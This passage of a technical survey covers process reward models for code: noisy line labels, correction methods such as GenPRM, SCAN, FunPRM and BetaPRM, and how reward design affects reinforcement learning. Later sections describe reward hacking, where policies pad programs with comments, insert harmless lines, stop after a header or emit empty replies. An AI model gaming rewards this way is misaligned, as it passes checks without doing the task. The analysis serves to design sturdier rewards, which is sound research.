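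*StepCodeReasoner* (2026) gets closer to the code by asking models to judge intermediate states of a running program. Running the program gives the right answer, so human labels aren't needed. GPT-4o was right 72.6% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model 64.8%. But the task tests whether a model can follow what a program does. In the faulty `second_largest`, `best` is 0 after line 2, and a model can know that without noticing the mistake.

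Developers could make a line-level test from a collection of located bugs, such as the 809 in *SemLoc*, by cutting the buggy programs into prefixes. They would need to add correct programs, though, and the bugs come from existing projects instead of a policy's own attempts. Building a test from scratch wouldn't take a great deal of work. At the pace of the ORPS annotators, who produced about one usable label every two and a half minutes, labelling every line of 500 16-line programs would take about 340 hours, or twice that with two annotators per line.

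## Methods for removing or correcting wrong labels

Checking every label by hand would defeat the purpose of automatic labelling. Researchers instead leave out programs whose labels look doubtful or add little to training, adjust the labels, or train the PRM to estimate how reliable its own scores are. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. The main exceptions are Dai and colleagues' data selection and the learned corrections in FunPRM.

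### Training on programs that switch from right to wrong

Dai and colleagues sorted their labelled programs into three groups by what the binary search found. A "correct" program passes the tests. A "revised" program fails, but the search finds a prefix that the policy can complete successfully. A "wrong" program fails and has no such prefix. They trained PRMs on four selections of this data, used each PRM to train Doubao-Lite, and measured how many of LiveCodeBench's 612 problems the resulting policy solved.

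| Programs used to train the PRM | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 26.9 |
| All except those for problems where every program was wrong | 27.8 |
| Only those for problems with a mixture of outcomes | 26.9 |
| Only revised programs | **29.8** |

Using only the revised programs beat using the full dataset by 2.9 points, or about 18 problems. Doubao-Lite solved 28.2% after reinforcement learning without any PRM, slightly more than with any of the other three selections. The comparison covers one policy and one benchmark.

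Revised programs probably help most because their labels change partway through, from +1 to −1, so the PRM has to distinguish between lines of the same program. Every line of a correct program is labelled +1 and every line of a wrong one −1, and a PRM can fit those labels just by recognising the problem. In a 16-line revised program, the switch can come at any of 15 lines, which carries up to 3.9 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a single label shared by all 16 lines. The selection also drops the sound opening lines that get −1 only because the policy can't solve the problem.

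However, selection doesn't correct any labels. `second_largest` is a revised program, and the search usually returns line 8 as its first error, so the PRM still learns that the buggy line 2 is correct. Selection also introduces a bias. Every revised program fails its tests, so its last line always has the label −1, and the PRM is never trained on a finished program with a positive label. It could reduce its training error by giving all endings a low score. The good result suggests that this did little harm, perhaps because Dai and colleagues started the PRM from a value function already trained on passing programs.

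Quantity still matters. When they collected more programs per problem, the trained policy's results improved steadily.

### Keeping labels that two methods agree on

A vote among several judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. Comparing a judge's labels with those from sampled completions is more promising, because the two methods go wrong for different reasons. *GenPRM* labels each step of a mathematical solution both ways and discards the whole solution if the labels differ on any step. This removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 training examples.

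Filtering doesn't make up for poor sampled labels, though. *SCAN* used a 32-billion-parameter judge to filter two sets of about 100,000 mathematical solutions, one with ordinary sampled labels and one with labels that *SCAN* had already cleaned. The PRM trained on the first set had an F1 of 52.5 at locating errors on ProcessBench, compared with 60.8 for the PRM trained on the second.

On code, this kind of filter would remove many of the most useful examples. Suppose a judge picks line 2 of `second_largest` 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven lines at random. Binary search with the middling policy practically never returns line 2. The two methods therefore agree on only about 3% of such programs, all of them cases where the judge is wrong, so every program the filter keeps has the wrong line marked. The filter works well for bugs that no completion can repair, so the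 filtered training data for a PRM would contain plenty of those bugs and very few that a policy can work around.

Developers can see how well a filter worked by checking a sample by hand, as Gan and colleagues did for their PRM for bug-exposing tests.

### Comparing each step with the one before

A hard label records only whether some completion succeeded. *GenPRM* instead looks at how much each step changes the chance of success, which it calls relative progress:

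relative progress = success rate after the step ÷ success rate before it

A step counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.8. For the first step, the starting rate is the share of complete attempts that reach the right answer. The number of completions per step is 128 if that rate is below 0.1, 32 if it is 0.9 or higher, and 64 otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.8, the PRM trained on these labels had an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.2 for hard labels. The gain depends on the threshold. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 both gave 73.5, and a threshold of 1.0, which rejects any step that lowers the success rate, gave 72.3. Since 0.8 was the best of these four values on ProcessBench itself, the gain on new problems could be smaller. A variant that subtracts the two rates instead of dividing them scored 74.1 to 74.3.

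*SCAN* adjusts sampled labels using the completing model's "self-confidence", the share of its own complete attempts at a question that reach the right answer. The procedure has three parts:

1. Keep only questions on which the model's self-confidence is high. Treat its correct solutions to them as correct throughout, and sample eight completions per step only for solutions with a wrong answer.
2. Find the first step from which no completion succeeds, and label it 0. Sampled labels often place an error slightly too late, so treat the two steps before it as doubtful. Label each of those with its success rate divided by the self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1.
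3. Label all earlier steps 1.

Dividing the success rate by the model's self-confidence is meant to make labels from strong and weak models comparable. For example, a success rate of 0.45 from a model with self-confidence 0.9 and a rate of 0.30 from a model with self-confidence 0.6 both give a label of 0.5.

The table applies these rules to `second_largest`, using the exact success probabilities and assuming the policy solves the problem from scratch 90% of the time. The column for the subtraction variant uses a threshold of −0.3, one of the three that *GenPRM* tried.

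| Line | Success probability | Ratio to previous | Label from ratio | Change from previous | Label from change | *SCAN* label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | correct | 0 | correct | 1 |
| 2 (the fault) | 0.50 | 0.56 | **incorrect** | −0.40 | **incorrect** | 1 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.84 | correct | −0.08 | correct | 1 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.71 | incorrect | −0.12 | correct | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | incorrect | −0.10 | correct | 1 |
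| 6 | 0.12 | 0.60 | incorrect | −0.08 | correct | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.42 | incorrect | −0.07 | correct | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | incorrect | −0.05 | correct | 0 |

The ratio puts the first error on line 2, which binary search almost never does. It also marks lines 4 to 8 incorrect, but this matters only if the PRM trains on labels after the first error. Subtraction marks only line 2 incorrect. But on a hard problem where the policy starts with a success probability of 0.02, no line can lower that probability by more than 0.02, so subtraction would label every line correct.

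*SCAN* gives line 2, the faulty line, a label of 1 because it is six lines before line 8 and the rule treats only two lines as doubtful. Widening that range to six would lower the label to 0.56, but in *SCAN*'s experiments on mathematics, a wide range added noise and a range of two steps worked best.

Dividing one sampled rate by another also adds noise. If a harmless line leaves the success probability at 0.5, the ratio estimated from 64 completions before the line and 64 after it falls below 0.8 about 10% of the time. If the probability is 0.05, this happens about a third of the time, even with 128 completions before and 128 after. Relative progress therefore still produces many false negatives on hard problems.

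On ProcessBench, *SCAN*'s procedure reduced the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% when Llama 3.1 8B completed the solutions, and from 51.8% to 29.4% when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model did. Much of this drop probably comes from leaving out questions that the model seldom solves, because rescaling a label doesn't change which step is the first with no successful completions.

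The PRM trained on 197,000 of these solutions had an F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The paper also reports an improvement of 39.2 points, but that is relative to an untrained model acting as a judge, so it doesn't isolate the effect of cleaner labels. *SCAN*'s PRM still does poorly on hard problems. It marked 47.8% of correct solutions to Olympiad problems as error-free, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels.

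Neither *GenPRM* nor *SCAN* was tested on code. *GenPRM* was tested only on mathematics, and *SCAN* was tested on mathematics and one set of graduate-level science questions. On the science questions, *SCAN*'s PRM chose the right answer from eight candidates 39.4% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a majority vote.

### Completions that repair an earlier mistake

Xie and colleagues address completions that succeed only because they correct the step being tested. They use a language model to judge whether a later step in each successful completion explicitly revises or rejects the tested step. If so, they count the completion as a failure. The tested step gets a positive label only if at least one success remains.

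On mathematical solutions, this raised the share of steps where the labels agreed with people from 61.0–66.5% to 66.7–71.0%, depending on the completing model and which of two judges was used. People still disagreed with about three labels in ten.

The correction addresses only false positives. To reduce the remaining errors, Xie and colleagues have the PRM revise its own training labels:

1. Train a PRM on the current labels.
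2. Score every step with it.
3. Where the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, replace the label with the score.
4. Retrain, and repeat with a smaller threshold. They used 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1.

The table shows how PRMs trained on the same 128,000 solutions performed after each stage. The last column gives the share of problems solved when the PRM chose among eight solutions, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

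| Labels | Locating errors (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Repaired completions counted as failures | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| The same, with labels revised by the PRM | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The PRM improved by 27 points at locating errors and by 4.4 points at choosing solutions. Choosing with the original PRM was worse than taking a single solution from the same policy, which scored 72.7%. The final PRM only matched a majority vote, at 75.8%.

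Revising labels with the PRM's own scores works when most labels on similar prefixes are right. Suppose the PRM can't distinguish between the sound prefixes in a group, and 80% of them are labelled 1. The PRM scores each of them 0.8. At a threshold of 0.3, each label of 0 becomes 0.8 and each label of 1 stays the same, so the average label rises from 0.8 to 0.96.

The same arithmetic makes an error worse when most of the labels share it. After line 6 of `second_largest`, 92% of hard labels based on 20 completions are positive, though all of them should be negative if "correct" means free of faults. The PRM learns a score of 0.92, the revision changes the few correct labels from 0 to 0.92, and the average label rises to 0.99.

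Counting repairs as failures would only partly help with this bug. A judge should notice if a completion resets both variables to minus infinity after line 2. But a completion that ends with `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]` bypasses the faulty line without revising it, and a judge looking for explicit corrections could easily count that as a genuine success. A program can get around a mistake in many such ways, and Xie and colleagues tested only mathematics.

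### FunPRM's table of corrections

FunPRM is the most complete attempt so far to correct labels for code. Zhang and colleagues prompt the policy to divide its program into functions, with the main function first and the helpers after it. Each function counts as one step and begins with a short description of what it does.

For training, three language models wrote programs for 601 problems from LiveCodeBench and 800 from BigCodeBench. One of them, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, then completed each unfinished program several times to produce soft labels. The PRM is a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts "+" or "−" after each function. The function's score is the probability of "+" divided by the combined probability of "+" and "−", and a program's score is the average of its functions' scores.

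To correct these labels with the test results of finished programs, Zhang and colleagues give every unfinished program i its own adjustable number θᵢ in a table. The corrected label is the soft label plus θᵢ, kept between 0 and 1. They chose a table over a neural network because coding datasets are small and a network could overfit. Training repeats two updates:

1. **Inner update.** Take one training step on the unfinished programs with their corrected labels. If φ stands for the PRM's parameters, η for the learning rate and L for the loss, the new parameters are φ′ = φ − η∇L(unfinished programs, corrected labels).
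2. **Outer update.** Measure the loss of the updated PRM on finished programs, L(finished programs, test results), and adjust the table to reduce it.

The outer loss depends on the table only through φ′, so computing its exact gradient with respect to the table involves second derivatives. Zhang and colleagues approximate this gradient by evaluating the inner loss's gradient at two slightly different settings of the parameters.

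### What finished programs reveal about unfinished ones

This procedure rewards corrections that make the PRM better at scoring finished programs. It doesn't follow that the corrected labels on unfinished programs are closer to the truth. With squared error, and ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, the outer update on a single finished program m changes the correction for an unfinished program i in proportion to

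(rₘ − fₘ) × (∇fᵢ · ∇fₘ)

Here rₘ is the test result for the finished program, and fₘ and fᵢ are the PRM's scores for the two programs. The product ∇fᵢ · ∇fₘ measures how much training that raises one score also raises the other. The expression does not depend on whether program i contains a fault or can still be completed correctly.

If the product is zero, the PRM treats the two programs as unrelated and the label doesn't change, even if it is wrong. If the product is positive, the label falls whenever the PRM has scored the finished program too high.

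That can lower a label that was right. Suppose the policy splits the example into a main function that returns `top_two(nums)[1]` and a helper, `top_two`, that contains the loop and the bad starting values. The main function is correct, and if 80% of completions from it pass, its soft label is 0.8. The finished program fails, but the PRM scores it 0.7. Both texts begin with the main function, so their gradients probably point in similar directions, and the update pushes the main function's label below 0.8. Other finished programs that start the same way and pass will push it back up. The label ends up reflecting what helps the PRM predict final outcomes, which could add to the drift that makes many PRMs behave like ORMs.

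There is also reason to think the method can correct wrong labels. If false positive labels have trained the PRM to treat a mistaken starting value of 0 as correct, it will score finished programs with that mistake too high. When those programs fail their tests, the outer update lowers the labels on unfinished programs where the PRM detects the same pattern. This works only if the mistake appears in both finished and unfinished programs and the tests catch it.

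The table could also overfit, since it has one free parameter for every label it corrects. The finished programs come from the same attempts as the unfinished ones, so the outer loss isn't an independent check. A direct test would check the original and corrected labels against many more completions or against human labels. Zhang and colleagues instead measure how well the PRM chooses among eight finished programs.

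### One problem out of 131

To isolate the effect of the corrections, Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained with and without them, having each choose among programs that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems. They also tested a version without the division into functions. The problem counts are calculated from the published percentages for each difficulty level.

| Version | Problems solved (%) | Problems solved |
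|---|---|---|
| Without functions as steps | 80.1 | 105 |
| Without label correction | 80.2 | 105 |
| Full FunPRM | 80.9 | 106 |

Label correction accounts for a difference of only one hard problem, which could easily be chance, so the experiment gives almost no evidence for or against the corrections. The same applies to using functions as steps.

The evidence for FunPRM as a whole is stronger. On the same 131 problems, o4-mini solved 77.1% without selection, 79.4% when an ORM chose the program, and 78.1% when the choice was made by Skywork-PRM, a publicly available PRM for mathematics and code. Zhang and colleagues also tested four other models on 454 problems from LiveCodeBench and 340 from BigCodeBench. Each cell gives the percentage solved on LiveCodeBench, then on BigCodeBench.

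| Model writing the programs | No selection | ORM | Skywork-PRM | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 33.1 / 46.3 | 35.4 / 46.8 | 33.9 / 45.9 | **36.3 / 47.9** |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 / 41.8 | 28.4 / 40.6 | 29.3 / 42.1 | **29.7 / 43.8** |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.0 / 40.9 | 18.7 / 40.6 | 19.4 / 40.7 | **21.4 / 44.8** |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.9 / 36.3 | 18.0 / 39.0 | 18.7 / 37.4 | **19.6 / 39.7** |

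FunPRM came first in all eight comparisons, leading the ORM by 0.7 to 4.2 points. Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Without further training, selecting among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs with FunPRM also gave better results on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ than using unselected programs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead over Skywork-PRM to label correction, but the two PRMs also differ in training data, base model and definition of a step. The prompt may also matter, because FunPRM's prompt tells the policy to divide programs into functions. The resulting code in the paper's examples is quite different from the baseline's, so the PRMs may not have chosen from the same candidates. To separate these effects, each PRM would have to be trained with and without corrected labels, then choose from the same programs on all 794 problems.

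### Scores that come with a reliability estimate

The methods so far try to give the PRM better labels. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, leave the labels alone and train the PRM to indicate when its score is uncertain. Their model, BetaPRM, produces two numbers for each prefix. The mean μ is the usual score, and the concentration κ measures how tightly the plausible success probabilities cluster around it. Together they define a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, with standard deviation

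σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.5, a concentration of 3 gives σ = 0.25 and a concentration of 99 gives σ = 0.05.

The training data records how many of 16 completions succeeded from each prefix. BetaPRM is trained to predict a distribution under which the observed counts are likely. An extra penalty discourages a high concentration when the distribution's mean is far from the observed fraction of successes.

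Ordinary PRM training already treats the label as a count, because for a single predicted probability, the negative log-likelihood of K successes in N completions equals N times the usual cross-entropy on the fraction K/N, plus a constant. Fitting a noisy fraction as though it were exact is therefore less of a problem than Li and colleagues suggest. BetaPRM differs from ordinary training by adding the concentration.

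The beta distribution's concentration can separate two situations that produce the same score. Suppose the PRM can't distinguish between the prefixes in a group, where half have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Their average is 0.5, and the best-fitting beta distribution has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.4. If every prefix in the group has a success probability of 0.5, the average is the same but σ approaches 0. A developer might want more samples in the first situation, where the PRM can't yet distinguish good prefixes from bad ones.

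Li and colleagues used the estimate to choose among 16 solutions to each problem, subtracting a penalty from a solution's score for its share of uncertain steps. The problems included images, and most were mathematical. Averaged over four benchmarks, BetaPRM beat an ordinary PRM trained on the same data by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. The two detected wrong steps about equally well, with BetaPRM's F1 scores between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher. The gain in selection therefore seems to come from discounting uncertain scores.

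The reliability estimate can also reduce computation. In a second experiment, the system generated solutions in batches and stopped when one was clearly ahead. If none was, it went back to a doubtful step in a closely ranked solution and continued from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

For code, a high concentration would mean that the PRM can predict the completing model's success rate precisely, not that the line is free of faults. After line 2 of `second_largest`, a well-trained BetaPRM could give a score of 0.5 with high concentration. If the tests contain only positive numbers, nearly every completion passes, and it could give a score close to 1 with equally high concentration. BetaPRM also needs a count for every prefix, which Dai and colleagues' binary search doesn't supply.

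### Labels without sampled completions

Gadetsky and colleagues avoid sampling noise by training their PRM on the probabilities that a language model gives to its own verdicts. They score several solutions together instead of one at a time. The language model reads the solutions in sequence, each with a proposed position for its error, so each marked solution serves as an example for those that follow. The model gave high scores whenever every solution was marked with an error at the same position, whether or not the positions were right, so they had to correct for this.

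The trained PRM improved most on harder mathematics, compared with the same model judging each solution separately. F1 rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on grade-school problems and from 29.4 to 42.7 on Olympiad problems. When choosing among eight solutions, the trained PRM picked a correct one for 60.1% of problems on average, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions.

The unsupervised PRM was also more robust as a reward. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with the human-labelled PRM, the model learned to exploit the PRM's flaws within 50 steps. With the unsupervised PRM, training ran to the end without visible exploitation. A general-purpose Qwen model of the same size eventually exploited both PRMs.

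This method removes errors caused by tests and by completing models, but keeps errors in the language model's own judgement, such as assuming that lists contain only positive numbers. Its published evaluations are all on mathematics.

ProVer (2026) has a judge propose the segment that decided the outcome, then checks the proposal by sampling continuations. This kind of check would suit `second_largest`. If the judge proposes line 2, a labeller can sample 20 completions from just before that line and 20 from just after it. The expected success rates are 0.90 and 0.50, and the difference is about three times its standard deviation. If the judge proposes line 7, the expected rates are 0.12 and 0.05, and the difference is smaller than its standard deviation, so the samples wouldn't confirm the proposal.

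The check needs only 40 completions because the judge has already picked out one place to test. Measuring the success rate after every line, with 20 completions per line, would take 160. The check still depends on the tests, since a bug they miss causes no drop in the success rate. It can also mistakenly confirm that a correct line is wrong if that line commits the policy to an algorithm the policy rarely finishes correctly.

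## What wrong labels do to the policy

Reinforcement learning can use a PRM's scores as part of the reward or as a prediction of the reward. Wrong scores do more lasting damage when they are part of the reward, because training then teaches the policy to maximize them.

### Dense reward and value initialisation

Dai and colleagues tested both uses in 2024 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy alongside a second model, the *value function*. Lambert defines the value function in *Reinforcement Learning* as the expected *return* from a given state, where the return is the sum of the rewards from that point on. PPO compares the return a program earned with the return the value function predicted, then makes choices that did better than predicted more likely and those that did worse less likely.

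As a dense reward, the PRM gives a score between −1 and +1 at the end of every line. A program with T lines earns

reward = R + (λ/T) × (sum of the line scores) − β × KL

R is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. KL measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, and β sets the size of that penalty. The weight λ is 0.25 for a failing program and 0.025 for a passing one. The larger weight lets the policy learn from failing programs, while the smaller one leaves it little to gain from exploiting the PRM once a program passes.

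Excluding the KL term, the reward is at most 0.25 for a failing program and at least 0.975 for a passing one, so wrong line scores can't give a failing program a higher reward than a passing one. But they can change the order among failing programs, and when every attempt at a task fails, only the line scores distinguish the attempts.

For value initialisation, Dai and colleagues started PPO's value function as a copy of the PRM. A PRM trained on completions already predicts something close to future reward, so the value function has less to learn. PPO then keeps training the value function on observed returns, and the reward stays the same.

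### Results with two policies

The table gives the percentage of problems that each trained policy solved in one attempt.

| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Doubao-Lite: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Dense reward | **76.0** | 63.4 | 28.5 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Value initialisation | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
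| Both | 74.3 | **65.4** | **30.1** | **70.9** | **63.8** | **29.8** |

Using the PRM in both ways gave the best result in five of the six columns. Of LiveCodeBench's 612 problems, Qwen solved about 16 more than it did without a PRM, and Doubao-Lite solved about 10 more. But value initialisation alone gave Doubao-Lite no gain on LiveCodeBench, and Qwen did worse on HumanEval with both uses than with either one alone.

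Scores hardly changed on hard problems, where a policy most needs a dense signal. With both uses, Qwen's score on LiveCodeBench's hard problems went from 1.4% to 1.7% and Doubao-Lite's from 1.7% to 1.6%. Qwen gained mainly on easy problems (60.9% to 66.3%) and Doubao-Lite on medium ones (7.2% to 12.0%). Completion labels are least reliable on hard problems, which may be part of the reason, but a 7-billion-parameter policy may also have been too weak to solve them with any reward.

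The PRM's effect also depended on program length. It helped with programs longer than 100 tokens, but its effect on shorter ones was neutral or slightly negative. Dai and colleagues suggest that on short programs a PRM behaves like a biased ORM, and that the policy has already explored those problems well. `second_largest`, at about sixty tokens, is in the range where the PRM didn't help.

The gain from value initialisation could also come from earlier training. The PRM began as the value function from an earlier reinforcement learning run, so the new run started with a value function that had already been fully trained once. None of the four settings starts from that earlier value function without the PRM labels, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the labels and how much from the earlier training.

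### Why a bad forecast does less harm

Suppose the policy has written line 1 of `second_largest`. It writes the correct line 2 80% of the time, after which it passes the tests 90% of the time. Otherwise it writes the faulty line 2, after which it passes 50% of the time. The value function should therefore predict 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, but one copied from a PRM with hard labels would predict about 1.00.

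| Forecast | Average advantage of the correct line | Average advantage of the faulty line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (right) | +0.08 | −0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 (too high) | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.40 |

Both advantages shift by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 0.40. Only the difference matters on average, because the probabilities of all possible next lines must add up to 1, so the policy can't make every line less likely. A wrong forecast makes individual updates noisier without changing their average direction.

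PPO usually departs from this ideal by replacing part of the observed return with the value function's later predictions. If the value function predicts 1.00 after both versions of line 2, that part of the calculation shows no difference between them, and the policy learns more slowly. This error shrinks as the value function keeps learning from real returns. If each update closes a tenth of the gap between a prediction of 1.00 and the true value of 0.50, the error falls from 0.50 to 0.06 in 20 updates.

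Nothing comparable corrects a dense reward. A PRM that had learned the hard labels for `second_largest` perfectly would give its eight lines +1.00, +1.00, +1.00, +1.00, +0.98, +0.84, +0.28 and −1. The average is 0.64, so the faulty function receives a reward of 0.16. If the PRM marked every line from the bug onward as −1, the function would receive −0.19. With the PRM unchanged, the faulty function keeps receiving 0.16 throughout training, and the value function soon learns to predict that reward accurately.

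The effect is worst on tasks that the policy never solves. Hard labels can rank a wrong start on a simple algorithm (p = 0.05) above a correct start on a difficult one (p = 0.02). If every line in each attempt received the score those labels imply, the correct start would get −0.08 and the wrong one +0.07. Training would then move the policy towards the algorithm that can't work.

### Reward for padding

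A policy can also raise its reward without writing better code. If the reward is the sum of the line scores, every extra line with a positive score adds to it. Dai and colleagues divide by the number of lines to prevent this, but a policy could still raise the average by adding comments, so they label comments 0.

The table shows the effect on programs of ten lines. In its first two numeric columns, each comment scores +0.9.

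| Program | Sum of scores | Average | Average if comments score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten good lines at +0.6 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The same with ten comments | 15 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Ten bad lines at −0.6 | −6 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| The same with ten comments | 3 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

Giving comments a score of 0 removes the incentive to add them to good programs, where they lower the average score, but not to bad programs, where they raise it. If T lines average m, adding c comments changes the average to mT/(T + c), which is closer to 0. When m is negative, a policy that fails often can therefore halve its penalty by doubling the length of its programs with comments. Dividing by the number of lines that aren't comments would fix this.

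Delay is harder to prevent. Suppose the first three lines of a program score +0.9 and the next seven score −0.9 because the fourth line contains a mistake. The average is −0.36. If the policy inserts ten harmless assignments before the mistake, they also score +0.9, because the program can still be completed correctly at that point. The average rises to +0.27, although the program does exactly what it did before. This exploit works even when the PRM scores every prefix correctly.

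Stopping early works in a similar way. The prefix `def second_largest(nums):` deserves a score of +1, and a PRM that reads only the text so far can't detect that nothing follows. A policy that stops there fails the tests and gets a reward of 0.25, the most that any failing program can get. A full attempt gets about 1.025 if it passes and 0.16 if it fails like the worked example. Stopping after the header therefore gives a higher expected reward on any task that the policy solves less than about one time in ten. The KL penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

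### Four other ways to turn scores into rewards

Later work has kept the line scores but changed how training uses them. The table shows the reward that each of five rules assigns to the faulty line and the last line of `second_largest`, based on the hard-label scores above.

| Rule | Line 2 (the fault) | Line 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, with a weight of 0.25 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Change in score from the previous line | 0 | −1.28 |
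| Lowest score only | 0 | −1 |
| Line scores count only if the tests pass | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed total, divided according to the scores | 17% of the total | under 1% of the total |

No rule penalises line 2 directly, because it was wrongly labelled correct. But reinforcement learning also credits each line with later rewards, so a penalty on line 8 counts against the seven lines before it too, much as a failed test would. With labels this late, rewarding the change in score or using only the lowest score is close to using an ordinary outcome reward. The policy learns that the program was bad but learns little about where the bug is.

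Rewarding each line by the change in score is a form of *potential-based shaping*. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged, whatever the scores are. If Φₜ is the PRM's score after line t, the reward for that line is Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁. The rewards from line t to the end add up to the final score minus Φₜ₋₁. The proof requires the final score to be 0 for every finished program, so the sum is −Φₜ₋₁. Line t is then credited with the test result minus the PRM's score for the lines before it, just as if a value function had been subtracted. Errors in the scores therefore cause the same limited harm as errors in a value function's forecast. Padding the program with comments that leave the score unchanged also earns no reward.

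The guarantee no longer holds if the PRM's own score for the finished program stays in the sum. The total is then that final score minus a constant, so the PRM acts as an ORM and the policy can exploit it in the same way.

*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (Tian, Tang and Wu, 2026) avoids this by using scores from running the program. The policy writes a drawing program, receives the resulting picture, and then revises the program. The reward for the first version is the final score, and the reward for the revision is the improvement. They point out that rewarding the first version for the improvement too would favour poor first versions, which leave more room to improve. After training, 92.7% of first versions produced a picture, compared with 88.3% for a policy given the same number of extra steps of ordinary training. The method scores whole programs, so it doesn't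 test line scores.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURE, a method for mathematics that values a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. PURE credits every step up to and including that one with the lowest score, and later steps with 0. In practice, it uses a smooth version of this rule that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.

With the usual sum of future scores, training collapsed at step 25. The policy had learned to write introductory "thinking" steps, which scored well, without solving the problem. With the minimum rule, the policy needed about 30% as many steps to match the accuracy of one trained on verified answers. But at step 270 it began to exploit the PRM with replies that were empty or said only something like "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues trace this to the same weakness that would let a policy stop after a function header: the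 PRM scores a step without accounting for whether more text will follow. People had labelled the PRM's training data, so cleaner labels alone wouldn't have prevented this exploit.

Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The average over five benchmarks was 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for the PRM alone and 48.3% for verified answers alone. Nearly all of that lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions. On the other four benchmarks, the three averages are between 45.3% and 46.0%.

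For code, the minimum rule would resist padding, because extra lines can't raise the lowest score. However, it would be sensitive to false negatives. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound lines, independently of one another, 56% of correct 16-line programs will contain at least one such line and so get a low score overall.

In ReCode, Fan and colleagues give a process reward only to programs that pass all the tests. Their reward model scores the reasoning that the policy writes before the code, not the lines of code. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model averaged 50.4% over several code benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on test results, and 58.5% with ReCode.

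When the process reward was added for all programs, it rose almost to its maximum of 1.0 within 50 steps, while the policy stopped improving. Under this scheme, a failing program with a perfect reasoning score earned as much as a passing program with a reasoning score of zero. Weighting the process reward by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict rule.

Fan and colleagues' ReCode gives failing programs no process reward, while Dai and colleagues give them ten times the weight of passing ones. The results don't contradict each other, because Dai and colleagues' weight of 0.25 is too small for a failing program to score as high as a passing one, and ReCode's comparison didn't include such a small weight. Withholding the reward protects the policy from wrong scores on failing programs, but it also removes the signal on hard tasks where every attempt fails. ReCode's process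 reward helps when every attempt passes, because the test results alone would then give the policy nothing to learn from. It also depends on the tests, since an incorrect program that passes receives the process reward too.

In *BoostAPR*, Li and colleagues use one model to score a whole patch and another to divide that score among its edits. The shares always add up to 1, so wrong line scores can move reward between edits but can't add to the total, even if the patch is padded. The total can still be wrong because it comes from a learned model instead of the tests themselves.

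Dividing the score in this way raised the share of bugs fixed from 38.3% to 40.7% on SWE-bench Verified (about 12 more bugs out of 500) and from 19.2% to 24.8% on Defects4J (about 47 more out of 835). Over three training runs, the SWE-bench gain had a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.6 points. Training also reached 38.3% in about 200 steps instead of 300.

When the total is negative, the published formula gives the better edit most of the penalty. For example, two edits with line scores of 1 and 0 receive 88% and 12% of the total, which works as intended when the total is +0.5 but not when it is −0.5. This probably matters little in practice, because the target scores are negative mainly for patches that can't be applied.

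### Random errors in test results

Researchers measure how errors affect a policy by adding a known amount of noise to the reward and grading the trained policy with clean tests. Most of these experiments change the result for a whole program.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the case where errors depend only on whether a program is right. If the reward accepts a share b of wrong programs and rejects a share a of correct ones, a correct program earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b. The difference is

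J = 1 − a − b

If J = 1 − a − b is positive, correct programs become more common, but more slowly than with clean rewards. If J is 0, the rewards give the policy nothing to learn from, and if J is negative, wrong programs come to dominate. The same factor narrows the range of a PRM's scores when its labels have constant error rates a and b.

By this measure, even poor tests provide a substantial training signal. On ordinary problems, the original CodeContests tests accepted 23.7% of wrong programs and rejected 1.0% of correct ones, so J, which is one minus the sum of these two error rates, is 0.75.

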